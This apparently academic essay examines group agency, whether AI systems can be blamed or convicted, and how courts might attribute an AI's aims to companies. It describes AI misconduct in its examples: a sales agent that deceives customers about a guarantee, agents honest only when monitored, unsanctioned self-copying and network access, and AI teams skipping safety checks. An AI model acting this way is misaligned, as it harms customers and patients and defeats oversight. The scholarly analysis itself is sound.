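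Even given the theorem, what the members think and the procedure they follow together fix the group's attitudes. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. But the members' opinions on one issue don't always settle the group's attitude on that issue. Suppose a second committee has one member who accepts both premises and two who reject both. It splits one to two on the recall, as the first committee did, but it rejects both premises, so there is no recall, whereas the first committee's company does recall its product.

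### The indispensability argument

A group's judgments may differ from its members' without the group being an agent. List fills the gap with an argument that runs from explanation to existence:

1. We can't make sense of how certain organised groups behave unless we treat them as intentional agents.
2. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without attributing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has the property.
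3. So we have a provisional justification for believing that these groups really are intentional agents.

The first premise is partly a claim about social science. Economists model firms as maximising profit, and international relations scholars model the Cold War as a game between two rational players. List observes that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. The premise covers only groups whose behaviour we need to explain by treating them as rational agents. It excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, and workers on strike, whose behaviour we can explain through what each of them wants.

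The second premise is a principle that many philosophers accept about physics, applied to groups. We believe in electromagnetic fields because we can't explain certain phenomena without them. This justification is provisional because a better theory might explain the same phenomena without fields.

Lars Moen rejects the first premise. In *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023), he argues that List and Pettit overlook that members act strategically. B, for instance, thinks the product is dangerous but doesn't want a recall. If she knows that the votes on the premises will decide the matter, she can vote that the product is safe. The danger premise then fails by two votes to one, and there is no recall. The company's official view is now that the product is safe, though two of the three members think it is dangerous. B's strategy explains this result, which would baffle someone who regarded the company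 as a single agent weighing evidence. In an earlier paper, Moen argues that when groups form false beliefs, treating them as agents doesn't help to explain or predict what they do.

This is a good objection to explaining how a group forms its views without looking at its members, but a weaker objection to explaining what the group does next in the same way. Once the company has recorded that the product is safe, it will probably keep selling it and tell the regulator there is no problem. An outsider could predict this from the record without having heard of B. The version of the safety committee in which members vote honestly is also less typical than it looks, since B and C both have a reason to vote tactically.

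Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that even if treating a group as an agent helps explain what it does, it doesn't follow that the group agent exists. She is replying to List and Pettit's later book, *Group Agency* (2011), which argues that it is often simpler to describe a group as one agent. Spiegel agrees but thinks this is only a matter of convenience. She points out that the laws of thermodynamics are simpler than a description of every particle in a gas, yet they reduce to statistical mechanics. In the same way, we could in principle trace whatever a group does to individuals, even if the account became very long.

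The comparison with gases helps Spiegel less than she thinks. Physicists can explain temperature in terms of the motion of molecules without concluding that gases have no temperature. Group intentions could likewise be real even if they consisted entirely of facts about people and procedures. Spiegel is more convincing when she says that supervenience adds nothing to the case for group intentions. Supervenience is a claim about how a group's attitudes would depend on its members' attitudes if the group had any, and whether it has any is the point in dispute.

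### Being an agent and being treated as one

Daniel Dennett's theory would make the argument much shorter. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards something means treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicting its behaviour on that basis. This doesn't help with a volcano, since physics gives better predictions, but it works well for people and complex animals and, according to many theorists of group agency, for companies. Dennett requires nothing more, because he defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

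List regards successful interpretation only as good evidence of agency, because he thinks an agent must really have the belief-like and goal-like states that the interpretation attributes to it. His view therefore implies that an interpretation can work well and still be wrong. For example, a shell company that does whatever its owner orders will behave as if it had plans, but the plans are the owner's. Pettit responds to a similar worry about remote control by pointing out that the groups he has in mind form their judgments through their own procedures.

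The difference affects what conduct can prove. On Dennett's view, a rich enough pattern of purposeful conduct settles whether a company has intentions. On List's view, the same pattern could mislead us, and it makes sense to look inside the company at how it keeps its records and reaches its decisions. (List extends his argument to AI systems, where looking inside is a different kind of task.)

### An intention, or just a result?

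An individualist can accept this whole account of the safety committee and still deny that the company intends the recall. B and C agreed to follow the procedure, and it produced a result neither of them wanted. The same can happen when people agree to settle a matter by tossing a coin, and nobody thinks the coin intended the result.

Pettit would answer that a company deciding by coin toss may order a recall today and cancel it tomorrow for no reason. He requires an intentional subject to keep its attitudes consistent over time, revise them when the evidence changes and act on them. A company that calls off the recall when it learns that the fix doesn't work, and tries another way to reach customers who ignore the first letter, is treating the recall as a means to an end, which a coin never does. A single odd vote is therefore weak evidence of a group intention, and most of the evidence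 has to come from what the company does in the following months.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, questions whether a mere collection of people has any reason to be consistent. In Townsend's example, a television station asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two want it to replace one or the other, but two oppose dropping *Game of Thrones* and two oppose dropping *Mad Men*. The viewers aren't being irrational; they just disagree, and a different pair makes up the majority each time. Townsend suspects that the safety committee's verdicts would look irrational only to someone who already thought of it as a single agent, in which case the dilemma can't explain how groups become agents.

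Pettit can reply that the committee's members, unlike the viewers, share a purpose. Each member wants the committee to do its job and can see that contradictory findings would prevent this, so each has a reason to keep the findings consistent. Townsend accepts that this explains the pressure on the members, but he still doubts that they can respond to it as a group before they are one. He tentatively suggests that a group's standing as a person depends partly on whether others recognize it as one. This is less of a puzzle for companies than for a group of friends, because founders and company law supply the decision procedure in advance, and creditors and regulators hold the company to its record from the start.

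There is a reasonable case that some well-organised companies have intentions of their own, in List's undemanding sense, but they may still lack the intention that a crime requires. Suppose the retailer's policy is to use any sales script that raises revenue and that its lawyers have cleared. A committee votes two to one that a script meets the first condition, and two to one that it meets the second, though only one member would use it. The script misstates the guarantee, and nobody on the committee has noticed. By Pettit's reasoning, the retailer intends to use the script but doesn't intend to deceive customers, because their false beliefs play no part in its reasons. If the committee had recorded that the script raises revenue *because* customers think the guarantee is short, deception would be the retailer's chosen means, even if most of the committee would have voted against it.

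## The view that an AI system could itself be to blame

If a company can have intentions of its own, then having intentions doesn't require a brain or a body. List argues that an AI system could therefore have them too, and that under certain conditions it might even be responsible for what it does.

### Agents made of people and agents made of circuits

In List's sense, an intentional agent must have belief-like states, goal-like states and the ability to act on the two together. For example, List meets all three conditions when he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

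List's definition relies on functionalism, the theory that a state counts as a belief or a goal because of what it does, whatever it is made of. He distinguishes three kinds of hardware that can support agency: biological in people and animals, electronic in robots and software, and social in companies, courts and states. A group agent is then a special case of an AI system, because people designed it and it takes in information, updates its records and selects actions, though it runs on employees and procedures instead of chips. List concludes that anyone who blames companies already blames one kind of artificial intelligence.

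The washing-machine retailer's sales agent appears to meet all three conditions. It takes in the product record, works towards higher revenue, and words its answer accordingly. List would count this only as evidence of agency. Experiments are needed to establish whether today's models have real aims, so this section assumes for now that the sales agent does.

### Fit to be held responsible

It would be tempting to argue that we should blame the agent because otherwise nobody is to blame. List rejects this shortcut, since a hurricane doesn't become responsible for its damage just because no person is. He proposes three conditions that anything must meet to be fit to be held responsible:

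- **Moral agency:** it can judge its choices right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to make those judgments, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control:** it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

The case for blaming the sales agent is strongest on knowledge, because the agent had just read the record. If the record had wrongly listed one year, the agent would have been mistaken rather than dishonest.

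It is less clear whether the agent controlled its answer. Nothing stopped it from telling the truth, and its instructions gave it a motive to lie but didn't order it to. But language models usually generate each word partly at random, so the same agent might lie to one customer and tell the truth to another who asked the same question. If the difference is due to chance alone, the agent doesn't control which answer it gives. It would look more like control if the agent lied more often when the extra cover was more profitable.

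Moral agency is the hardest condition to establish. Most current models, when asked whether a shop may lie about a guarantee, will answer that it may not. The sales agent lied anyway, but so does a human salesman who knows better, and we blame him because he could have responded to the reasons against lying. A single lie therefore can't settle whether the sales agent is able to respond to such reasons.

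*AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2019) uses a test of responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A responsible agent must decide by a mechanism that is "moderately reason-responsive", which means that the agent recognises strong reasons against an act and holds back in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. More trials might show whether the sales agent meets this test. Researchers could tell it that the customer is short of money, or that lying about guarantees is illegal, and count how often it still lies. If it became honest only when told that someone was checking, that would suggest it was sensitive to detection and not to morality.

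Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism behind an action to be the agent's own, which is hard to establish for a system whose dispositions a developer trained into it. List replies that parents do much to shape their children, yet we don't normally hold them responsible for what their adult children do. The comparison is slightly too generous to AI systems, because adult children have usually spent years outside their parents' control and don't get daily instructions from them.

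List wrote in 2021 that there was still a big gap between intentional agency and moral agency in AI systems. Following Pettit, List calls something "conversable" if we can challenge it with moral reasons and it can justify itself in return. Companies do this through ethics committees and compliance departments, for example. Language models have narrowed the gap in one respect since 2021, because they can now discuss moral reasons fluently, but this matters little unless the reasons affect what they do.

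One of the paper's referees objected that a company may respond to moral reasons only because its people do, whereas an AI system has no people inside it. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole is conversable, and that a different mechanism could give a machine the same capacity. An AI system could then still be a moral agent, but List loses some of the support he wanted from the comparison, because companies show only that a moral agent can be built out of other moral agents, not out of parts that have no moral sense.

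### A theorem that does not carry over

List concedes that he has no theorem about AI systems and their makers to match the one that he and Pettit proved about groups.

List doesn't think he needs such a theorem for AI systems. The members' attitudes, together with the group's procedures, make up the group's attitudes, so a sceptic can suspect that talk of the group is only a way of talking about the members. The theorem answers that suspicion. The suspicion doesn't arise for an AI model, because its makers cause it to be as it is but aren't parts of it. If every engineer at the developer changed her mind tonight about lying to customers, the retailer's agent would behave tomorrow exactly as it did today.

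He is right that we can't reduce the agent's states to the engineers' states, but this condition is very easy to meet. A thermostat's setting is also distinct from anything in its manufacturer's mind, and nobody blames thermostats. In the company case, the theorem also gave some positive support by showing that a group can arrive at a view its members do not hold. For an AI system, that support has to come entirely from evidence about the system itself.

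List also thinks people can share responsibility for what an AI system does if they knowingly operate it, authorise its use or design it. In the washing-machine case, the retailer authorised the agent and the developer designed the model behind it. Any blame the agent bore would be in addition to theirs.

### A licence to operate

List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings, such as medicine, finance or war, only if structures are in place to make the system, or at least its legal representatives, fit to be held responsible. An applicant for a licence would have to show that the system meets his three conditions or that named representatives take full responsibility. The regulator could also require assets or insurance to cover fines and compensation. List wants to prevent anyone from escaping liability by blaming the algorithm.

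Developers could try to pursue the first option in two ways. They could program moral rules into the system, which makes it easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write morality down completely. Or they could train it on examples, as with a self-driving car that learns from thousands of traffic situations paired with the right response. That may come closer to human judgment, but it is harder to verify. List also commends an "ethical black box", proposed by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, which, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would let investigators reconstruct a decision after an accident. Where a responsible system isn't realistic, he would accept strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm, even if they weren't at fault.

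In practice, companies would probably rely mostly on the fallback. A company that can get its licence by accepting responsibility has little reason to prove that its software is a moral agent, and regulators would be relieved not to have to judge. This transfer of responsibility ensures that somebody compensates the victim of a lie, but it doesn't settle who is to blame, because a company can take on the duty to pay for a lie it didn't tell. The sales agent might never come before a regulator anyway, since few people would call selling washing machines high-stakes.

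### From guilty companies to guilty machines

Some lawyers have gone further than List and argued for convicting machines. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, made the case in his 2013 book *When Robots Kill*. According to Reason's *Roombas in the Big House?*, he sees social benefits in holding AI systems criminally liable, and a legal precedent in the treatment of companies. Companies can already be convicted even though they have no bodies or feelings, so it would be inconsistent to exempt machines for lacking them.

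The corporate precedent gives Hallevy's argument limited support because, under most of the rules courts use, a company is guilty of a crime of intent only through a guilty human. If an AI system acted without a guilty human, there would be no human intent to attribute to it.

In *Robot Criminals*, Hu (2019) defends the narrower position that a robot should be criminally liable only if it can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons for them. If such a robot falls below society's minimum moral standards, Hu thinks that calling it a criminal can censure the wrong and ease the victims' distress. Manufacturers, trainers and owners would remain liable for their own crimes, but sometimes no human is sufficiently at fault, and then only the robot could be convicted.

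Lagioia and Sartor ask whether software can have the mental states that make up *mens rea*. They think both people and machines can have beliefs, awareness and intentions if we describe them by what information they have and what outcomes they pursue, leaving out how brains or circuits work. They compare two medical robots. One gives a drug according to the standard protocol and kills a patient who has an allergy it doesn't know about. The other knows about the allergy and gives the drug to kill the patient, perhaps to save the cost of treatment.

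Even someone who thinks it absurd to blame a robot has a reason to distinguish these cases, because they need different fixes. To prevent the accident, engineers must give the robot better knowledge or let it do less. To prevent the killing, they only have to stop it from adopting that kind of plan, and it can remain just as capable. Similarly, if the sales agent misstates the guarantee because the product record is wrong, the retailer should correct the record, but that won't help if the agent reads the record correctly and lies.

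Lagioia and Sartor also make convicting an AI system seem a smaller step than it might, because the system would need to be a legal person only in a thin sense, meaning that the law gives it at least one duty or right. Slaves in some legal systems were legal persons only in this sense, since they were subject to criminal law but lacked most of the rights of free people. A legislature could therefore make an AI system answerable for crimes without giving it the right to own property or to continue existing. Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, accordingly counts Lagioia and Sartor among the "moderates" in this debate, and Hallevy and Hu among the "expansionists".

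In *Forms of Robot Liability*, the German criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend accepts that AI systems and companies pose a similar problem, since in both cases it can be impossible to find the individual at fault. But he regards corporate guilt as a legal trick. In his view, everyone knows that a company can't form an intent, and the law treats it as if it could because this makes companies choose, train and supervise their staff more carefully.

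Weigend then asks why the same approach wouldn't work for robots. He answers that a company can make free decisions through its managers, and that the threat of punishment can persuade those managers to behave better and compensate victims. Today's robots can do none of this, though people can reprogram them. He concludes that punishing them makes no sense, but allows that later robots might be different. He would rather hold the company that controls and benefits from a robot criminally liable, if the company was at least negligent.

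This is a good reply to Hallevy. If corporate guilt is a useful fiction, it is useful because there are people inside the company to respond to it. List can resist the argument because he doesn't think the company's agency is a fiction. But he still has to show that a machine can be a *moral* agent, and the people inside the company matter to that question too.

### Which AI did it?

A court willing to blame an AI system for the lie about the guarantee would need to decide what to put on trial. One candidate is the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds. The developer may be renting the same weights to thousands of other businesses. Another candidate is the running copy that handled this customer's chat and stopped when the chat ended. A third is the persona, the name and character that the retailer's instructions give the agent, which the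 retailer could quickly move to a rival developer's model. The "agent" might also be several AIs working together, with one reading the product record, another writing the reply and a third taking the payment.

The problem hardly arises with a human salesman, because his body, memory and character stay together. In an AI system they can be widely separated, as *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows with an imagined case set in 2030. A homeowner lets Claude speed up the internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7 and sends out a cluster of small Qwen models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen copies no longer exist. An agent calling itself a version of Claude approved one of the connections, and no one admits to having sent that agent.

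Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need. "Thin" identity ties each AI action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the one that misbehaved. They illustrate the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something bad, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as either of them prospers, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. On this account, goals rather than hardware determine what counts as a single AI agent.

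That rule gives an untidy answer in the washing-machine case. Two rival retailers might rent the same model, and each copy would then be trying to take customers from the other, so the weights can't be what wants this retailer's revenue. Yet a readiness to lie for revenue seems to belong largely to the model, since the models in the KnownLieBench tests differed so widely. So while a human liar has the disposition to deceive, the goal and the plan together, here the disposition may lie in the weights, the goal came from the retailer's instructions, and the plan to deceive this customer existed only in a copy that has since stopped running.

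### Giving the machine a company

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Every act on its behalf would have to carry a secure digital certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. The law would require an identifiable owner, so the certificate would link each act to a person, which solves the problem of thin identity.

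Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any long-term goal, and the A-corp would hold both. An AI manager that shared control with AIs whose goals differed from its own would risk losing these resources, so it would have reason to check those AIs carefully. A-corps that checked badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals, and to obey the law because damages are expensive.

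This is a promising answer to the question of who pays. The customer would have a defendant with assets, and she wouldn't need to know which of a dozen AIs wrote the false sentence. The prediction about coherent goals is shakier. It describes where competition would lead in the long run, so it gives little reason to expect coherent goals from a new A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues don't identify which AI to blame, and they don't really aim to. They call their reasoning purely pragmatic and want penalties to change what AIs do, whether or not any AI deserves them. If anything were to blame, it would be the A-corp, a group agent with AIs as members. The theorem about groups would apply to it if its AI managers voted on connected questions, since the proof doesn't require human voters. But Arbel and colleagues design the A-corp to obey the law even if none of its managers care about obeying it.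 Although that may be sensible regulation, nothing in the design gives the A-corp the moral agency that List's case for blame requires.

### When a team lets something through

It can already be hard to locate a fault in a team of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how far to put safety ahead of cost. Sometimes a single agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model.

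Most of the teams did worse on safety. When a team built the program, the share of sepsis cases it caught was lower by about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, and only about one with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, a lone agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. When the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to about 4 points. Teams improved by about 26 points when the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and let it change any file. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on a second task, recommending news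 articles. All the models came from one developer, Anthropic.

The weights were the same whether the agent worked alone or in a team, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. The individual copies mostly did the work they were given. But the work was organised differently in a team, and the failure resembled the one on the ferry, where each officer assumed that somebody else had closed the doors. Whoever sets up such a team can appoint a safety lead, and after this study a deployer who doesn't has less of an excuse.

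Srinivasan and colleagues call the pattern "diffusion of responsibility", a term from psychology for the way bystanders each leave a rescue to someone else. The term describes how the agents behaved and doesn't mean that there was less blame overall. A human bystander who waits for someone else to act can still be at fault. The results also don't suggest that any team wanted patients to die. They are relevant to carelessness, and showing that a team deceived customers on purpose would require different evidence.

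### What punishment would achieve

A court could do something to each of these candidates, but the results would vary a good deal.

| What the court punishes | How | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Order the developer to retrain or withdraw the model | Could prevent similar lies elsewhere, but would disrupt businesses whose agents never lied |
| The running copy | Shut it down | None, because it stopped when the chat ended |
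| The persona | Ban the name and character | The retailer gives the same model a new name |
| The team | Order the deployer to reorganise it | Could help if one agent takes charge of checking the others |
| An A-corp | Fine it | Gives its AI managers a reason to supervise, if they want to keep its money |

Retraining a model or reorganising a team is a repair rather than a punishment, like a carmaker's recall of faulty brakes. A regulator could order one without deciding whether the AI was guilty. By contrast, Weigend argues that retribution presupposes an offender that can in some way feel punished and connect the punishment with what it did.

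Deterrence is more plausible than he allows. Arbel and colleagues point out that AI agents already change course when one route becomes slow or expensive, and they have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. But a penalty can influence an agent only if the agent learns of it, and a retailer that can warn its sales agent about fines for lying can also tell it not to lie. Arbel and colleagues would answer that people can't foresee everything they need to forbid, and nobody at the retailer foresaw this lie. A general instruction to obey consumer law would cover unforeseen cases too, though, and an agent that ignored the instruction might also ignore the fine.

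That leaves condemnation as a reason to punish a robot. The Swiss lawyers Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder, whose work Weigend discusses, argue that guilt depends on whom society treats as bound by its norms, not on free will. If people came to expect robots to respect norms, as they now expect companies to, convicting a robot could reaffirm a norm it had broken. Weigend finds this hard to disprove because it is a prediction about how people will come to see robots. He also cites a survey in which a fairly large share of the public supported punishing robots, although many people knew this wouldn't achieve punishment's usual aims.

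The customer who bought four years of needless cover might likewise feel better if a court declared the sales agent guilty. The retailer might welcome the verdict even more, especially if it drew attention away from the instruction to raise revenue. Hu's rule that humans remain liable for their own crimes would not fully prevent this, because perhaps nobody at the retailer committed a crime in the original case.

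## The view that an AI's aims should count as its company's intent

Courts could treat an AI system's aims as the intent of the company that uses it, rather than put the system itself on trial. American courts already attribute an employee's intent to the employer. The argument for extending this to AI begins with software taking over an employee's job.

### Replacing the guilty employee

In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis (2020) warns that companies will become increasingly immune to liability as they hand decisions from employees to algorithms. Under *respondeat superior*, the washing-machine retailer answers for the intent of any of its ten salesmen who lies to sell more cover. If it replaces all ten with an AI agent that tells the same lie, it still gains $180 at the customer's expense, but there is no salesman's intent for it to answer for.

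Diamantis's shorter piece, *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, gives more serious examples. A lender's software might approve mortgages in a racially discriminatory way, or a trading program might act on inside information. Existing rules cover cases where an employee built the program to break the law, but usually nobody will have done so. Finding a careless programmer may not help either, because many important offences require purpose or knowledge. Diamantis adds that this gap gives companies a reason to rush. Safe algorithms take years to build and test, but a company that automates early escapes liability for what its employees might have done.

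### Extending the company's mind

Diamantis's remedy draws on the "extended mind" thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which holds that a mind can include outside aids, such as a notebook, if they help enough with thinking. He applies this to companies, arguing that the law must sometimes treat a company as if it knows what is on its servers and intends what its automated systems decide. He doesn't claim that the systems have minds of their own.

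Diamantis uses parity to decide when a company should count as intending a system's decision. If an algorithm does a job that employees used to do, a court should find the same state of mind that it would find if employees had behaved the same way. Suppose the retailer's AI sales agent answers 2,000 questions about guarantees in a month. It states the guarantee's length correctly to people who have already bought cover and understates it to people who are still deciding. A human sales team with that record would obviously be lying to make sales, so the court should treat the retailer as intending to deceive. If the errors were scattered, overstating the guarantee as often as understating it, the same record in a human team would suggest bad training, and the retailer would be careless at most.

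Parity can also favour the company. Diamantis worries about rival retailers whose pricing programs settle on the same high prices. But under American competition law, human managers who watch and match each other's prices without agreeing to do so don't commit the offence of price-fixing. If the law treated the programs like managers, some of these retailers would still not be guilty of it.

The extended mind thesis applies better to knowledge than to intent. The retailer's product record works much like a notebook, so it is natural to say that the retailer knows the guarantee lasts five years. The sales agent, however, came up with a plan that nobody at the retailer had considered. Using the agent is more like sending a deputy to deal with a customer than looking something up in a notebook. The case for counting the agent's aims as the retailer's intent therefore has to rest mainly on parity,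 which doesn't depend on where the retailer's mind ends.

### Control and benefit

A court also has to decide whether the company acted. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, proposes that a company acts through an algorithm when it has substantial control over it and claims substantial benefits from it. Signs of control include designing, monitoring, modifying and overriding the algorithm, and being able to shut it down.

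Uber appeared to have all these powers over the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, so on this test Uber killed her. The result is less certain for Wanda Holbrook, whom a robot killed at a car-parts factory in 2015. The factory's owner benefited from the robot but doesn't seem to have designed it, and may not have been able to modify or stop it. If so, the robot's maker or whoever maintained it would be a more suitable defendant.

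Both companies behind the sales agent might meet the test. The retailer writes the agent's instructions, can read the chats and keeps the $180, while the developer can retrain the model and collects a fee. Diamantis accepts that several companies may control one algorithm in different ways, and that arguing about it in court will be expensive. He still prefers a flexible standard to a fixed rule, because companies would divide up their powers to stay just outside a fixed one.

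Under this test, Uber could have killed Herzberg without intending to, because the test attributes only acts. Diamantis wants courts to establish fault separately, for example by inferring a state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Diamantis's later article, *Employed Algorithms* (2022), appears to close that gap between act and fault. It argues that a company should be liable for an algorithm it controls and benefits from "just as if the algorithm were a human employee". Prosecutors could then use the rules they already have. But those rules also make a company guilty when an employee disobeys it, which was Diamantis's long-standing objection to *respondeat superior*.

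### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay reach a similar position without a theory of the mind. They argue that courts use intent to allocate responsibility, and that intent in law has never been simply a report of what goes on in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later insisted that he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because it was reasonable to take his words and conduct as serious. American statutes also let software make binding contracts without a person reviewing each one. Gervais and Nay explain that the decision to use the software this way supplies the necessary intent.

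Proponents of this view would not grant AI systems legal personhood, but they treat that as a separate question from whose conduct a system's behaviour counts as. They attribute the behaviour to identifiable human principals, including those behind a company. They therefore reject both machine guilt and the idea that the law can ignore what a machine appears to be aiming at.

Gervais and Nay want courts to weigh several factors, with results that may differ between areas of law. They give weight to behaviour that is structured and predictable, persists and adapts despite obstacles, and leads people to rely on it. The sales agent looked up the true guarantee but gave the customer a false answer that would sell cover, and she relied on it. If she sued, a court might reasonably treat the lie as deliberate. That could matter a good deal to the retailer, because American tort law allows fewer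 defences to intentional wrongs than to careless ones and sometimes adds punitive damages.

The argument is weaker for criminal law, where Gervais and Nay rely mainly on recklessness. The court in *Lucy v. Zehmer* enforced the sale to protect a buyer who had taken the seller at his word, and it didn't have to blame the seller for anything. The seller also had a mind, and the court only refused to let him rely on what he privately thought. Finding a guilty intention where there may never have been one is a bigger step.

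Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using an AI system's behaviour only as evidence about people. A court would treat how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how it predicts consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph connecting the system to its developers, deployers and users, and use the graph to divide the blame.

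In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a user asks an AI called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots, and the user gave only a lawful, general order. Mukherjee and Chang want the court to look beyond the bots' behaviour to the human choices that shaped it.

In the washing-machine case, that method would trace the agent's pursuit of revenue to the retailer's instruction. It might trace the agent's readiness to lie to a developer who didn't train it well enough, or to a retailer who didn't test it. These findings are useful, but the human choices behind the agent's behavior are a lawful wish for revenue and some carelessness. The agent's goal-directedness is evidence of what the agent was trying to do, but it is evidence of a person's intent to deceive only if some person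 chose deception.

### The programmer's state of mind

Singapore's Court of Appeal took a more traditional approach in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using a computer program. In April 2017, a fault on the exchange cut off its usual price data. B2C2's program then sold ether at about 250 times the market price to customers whose positions the exchange was automatically closing. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

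Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 had known it. No human had agreed to the individual trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority considered what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had set the extreme price as a safeguard for when market data was missing and hadn't been trying to exploit anyone's mistake, so Quoine lost. Lord Mance dissented, and would have asked how a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen the trades.

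The majority's approach makes sense for a program that does only what its programmer wrote. The trial judge had stressed that the programs in this case were like that, and left open how the law should treat machines that could be said to have minds of their own. Neither the engineers who trained the sales agent's model nor the employee who told the agent to raise revenue knew that it would lie about this guarantee. A court following *Quoine* would therefore find no intent to attribute to either company.

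In *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007), an English judge accepted that someone can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine that processes information for a company. If a company can be deceived through its machine, it seems odd to insist that it can never deceive through one. But the two cases differ because deceiving someone requires an aim, while a company can be deceived when a false entry gets past a check it set up, and nobody has to show that the machine had an aim.

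The comparison has limits even on the victim's side. The Danish tax authority, SKAT, sued in London to recover about £1.4 billion in dividend-tax refunds that it said it had never owed. The High Court dismissed its claims in *SKAT v Solo Capital* in October 2025, and the judge was scathing about how little SKAT had done to check applications. An organisation that approves nearly every claim may struggle to prove that a lie made any difference.

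### Measuring what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to put a number on corporate knowledge. He argues that a company's knowledge depends on how quickly its people and systems can establish a fact and how reliable the answer would be. For each method the company could use, he calculates:

score = 1 / (1 + t/τ) × (1 − e)

Here *t* is the time the method takes, *τ* is a reference time that depends on the context, and *e* is the chance of at least one error. The company's score is the score of its best available method. The company counts as knowing the fact if its score reaches a threshold, which also depends on the context.

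Suppose we want to test whether the retailer knows that its agent is misstating guarantees, using a reference time of one hour and a threshold of 0.7. Reading the chats by hand would take employees 80 hours. Even if they made no mistakes, the score would be 1/81, or about 0.01. Now suppose the retailer has software that can compare every chat with the product record in 15 minutes. The first part of the formula is then 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If the search finds the relevant chats 95 per cent of the time and the comparison is right 95 per cent of the time, the method is right about 90 per cent of the time. The score is 0.8 × 0.90, or 0.72, so the retailer passes the threshold.

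If the retailer ran the search and found the lies, Perrier would say it had actual knowledge. If it could have run the search but didn't, it had only constructive knowledge, meaning it should have known. This is closer to negligence than to the knowledge the *Model Penal Code* requires. Deliberately avoiding a quick and reliable search would be worse, and Perrier suggests it could be evidence of wilful blindness.

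The result depends heavily on numbers that somebody has to choose. With a reference time of ten minutes instead of an hour, the same search scores only 0.36, and the retailer no longer counts as knowing. The formula also conflicts with one of Perrier's examples, in which a manufacturer's monitoring system finds that a medical device fails twice as often as it should. He says this gives the claim "the device is safe" a low score, but the formula includes only speed and reliability, so a good monitoring system would get the same high score whether or not the device was safe. The score measures how well a company can find out whether something is true, and a court would still need to look at what it found.

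A high score wouldn't establish intent either. The retailer might know all about the lies and wish that they would stop.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a real case of an automated system that may show what an organisation knew and intended. Australia calculates income support from what people actually earn each fortnight. Robodebt, which the federal government introduced in 2016, instead divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. If this suggested that they had received too much support, the scheme raised a debt against them.

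Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims support for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would therefore treat her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while she was claiming support, although she had earned nothing in that time, and might demand back money she was entitled to.

Ministers and senior officials said they hadn't known or understood what the scheme was doing. When victims brought a class action, the judge remarked that proving ministers and officials should have known averaging was unreliable was very different from proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. A later royal commission found enough evidence of wrongdoing by some individuals to justify civil action or prosecution.

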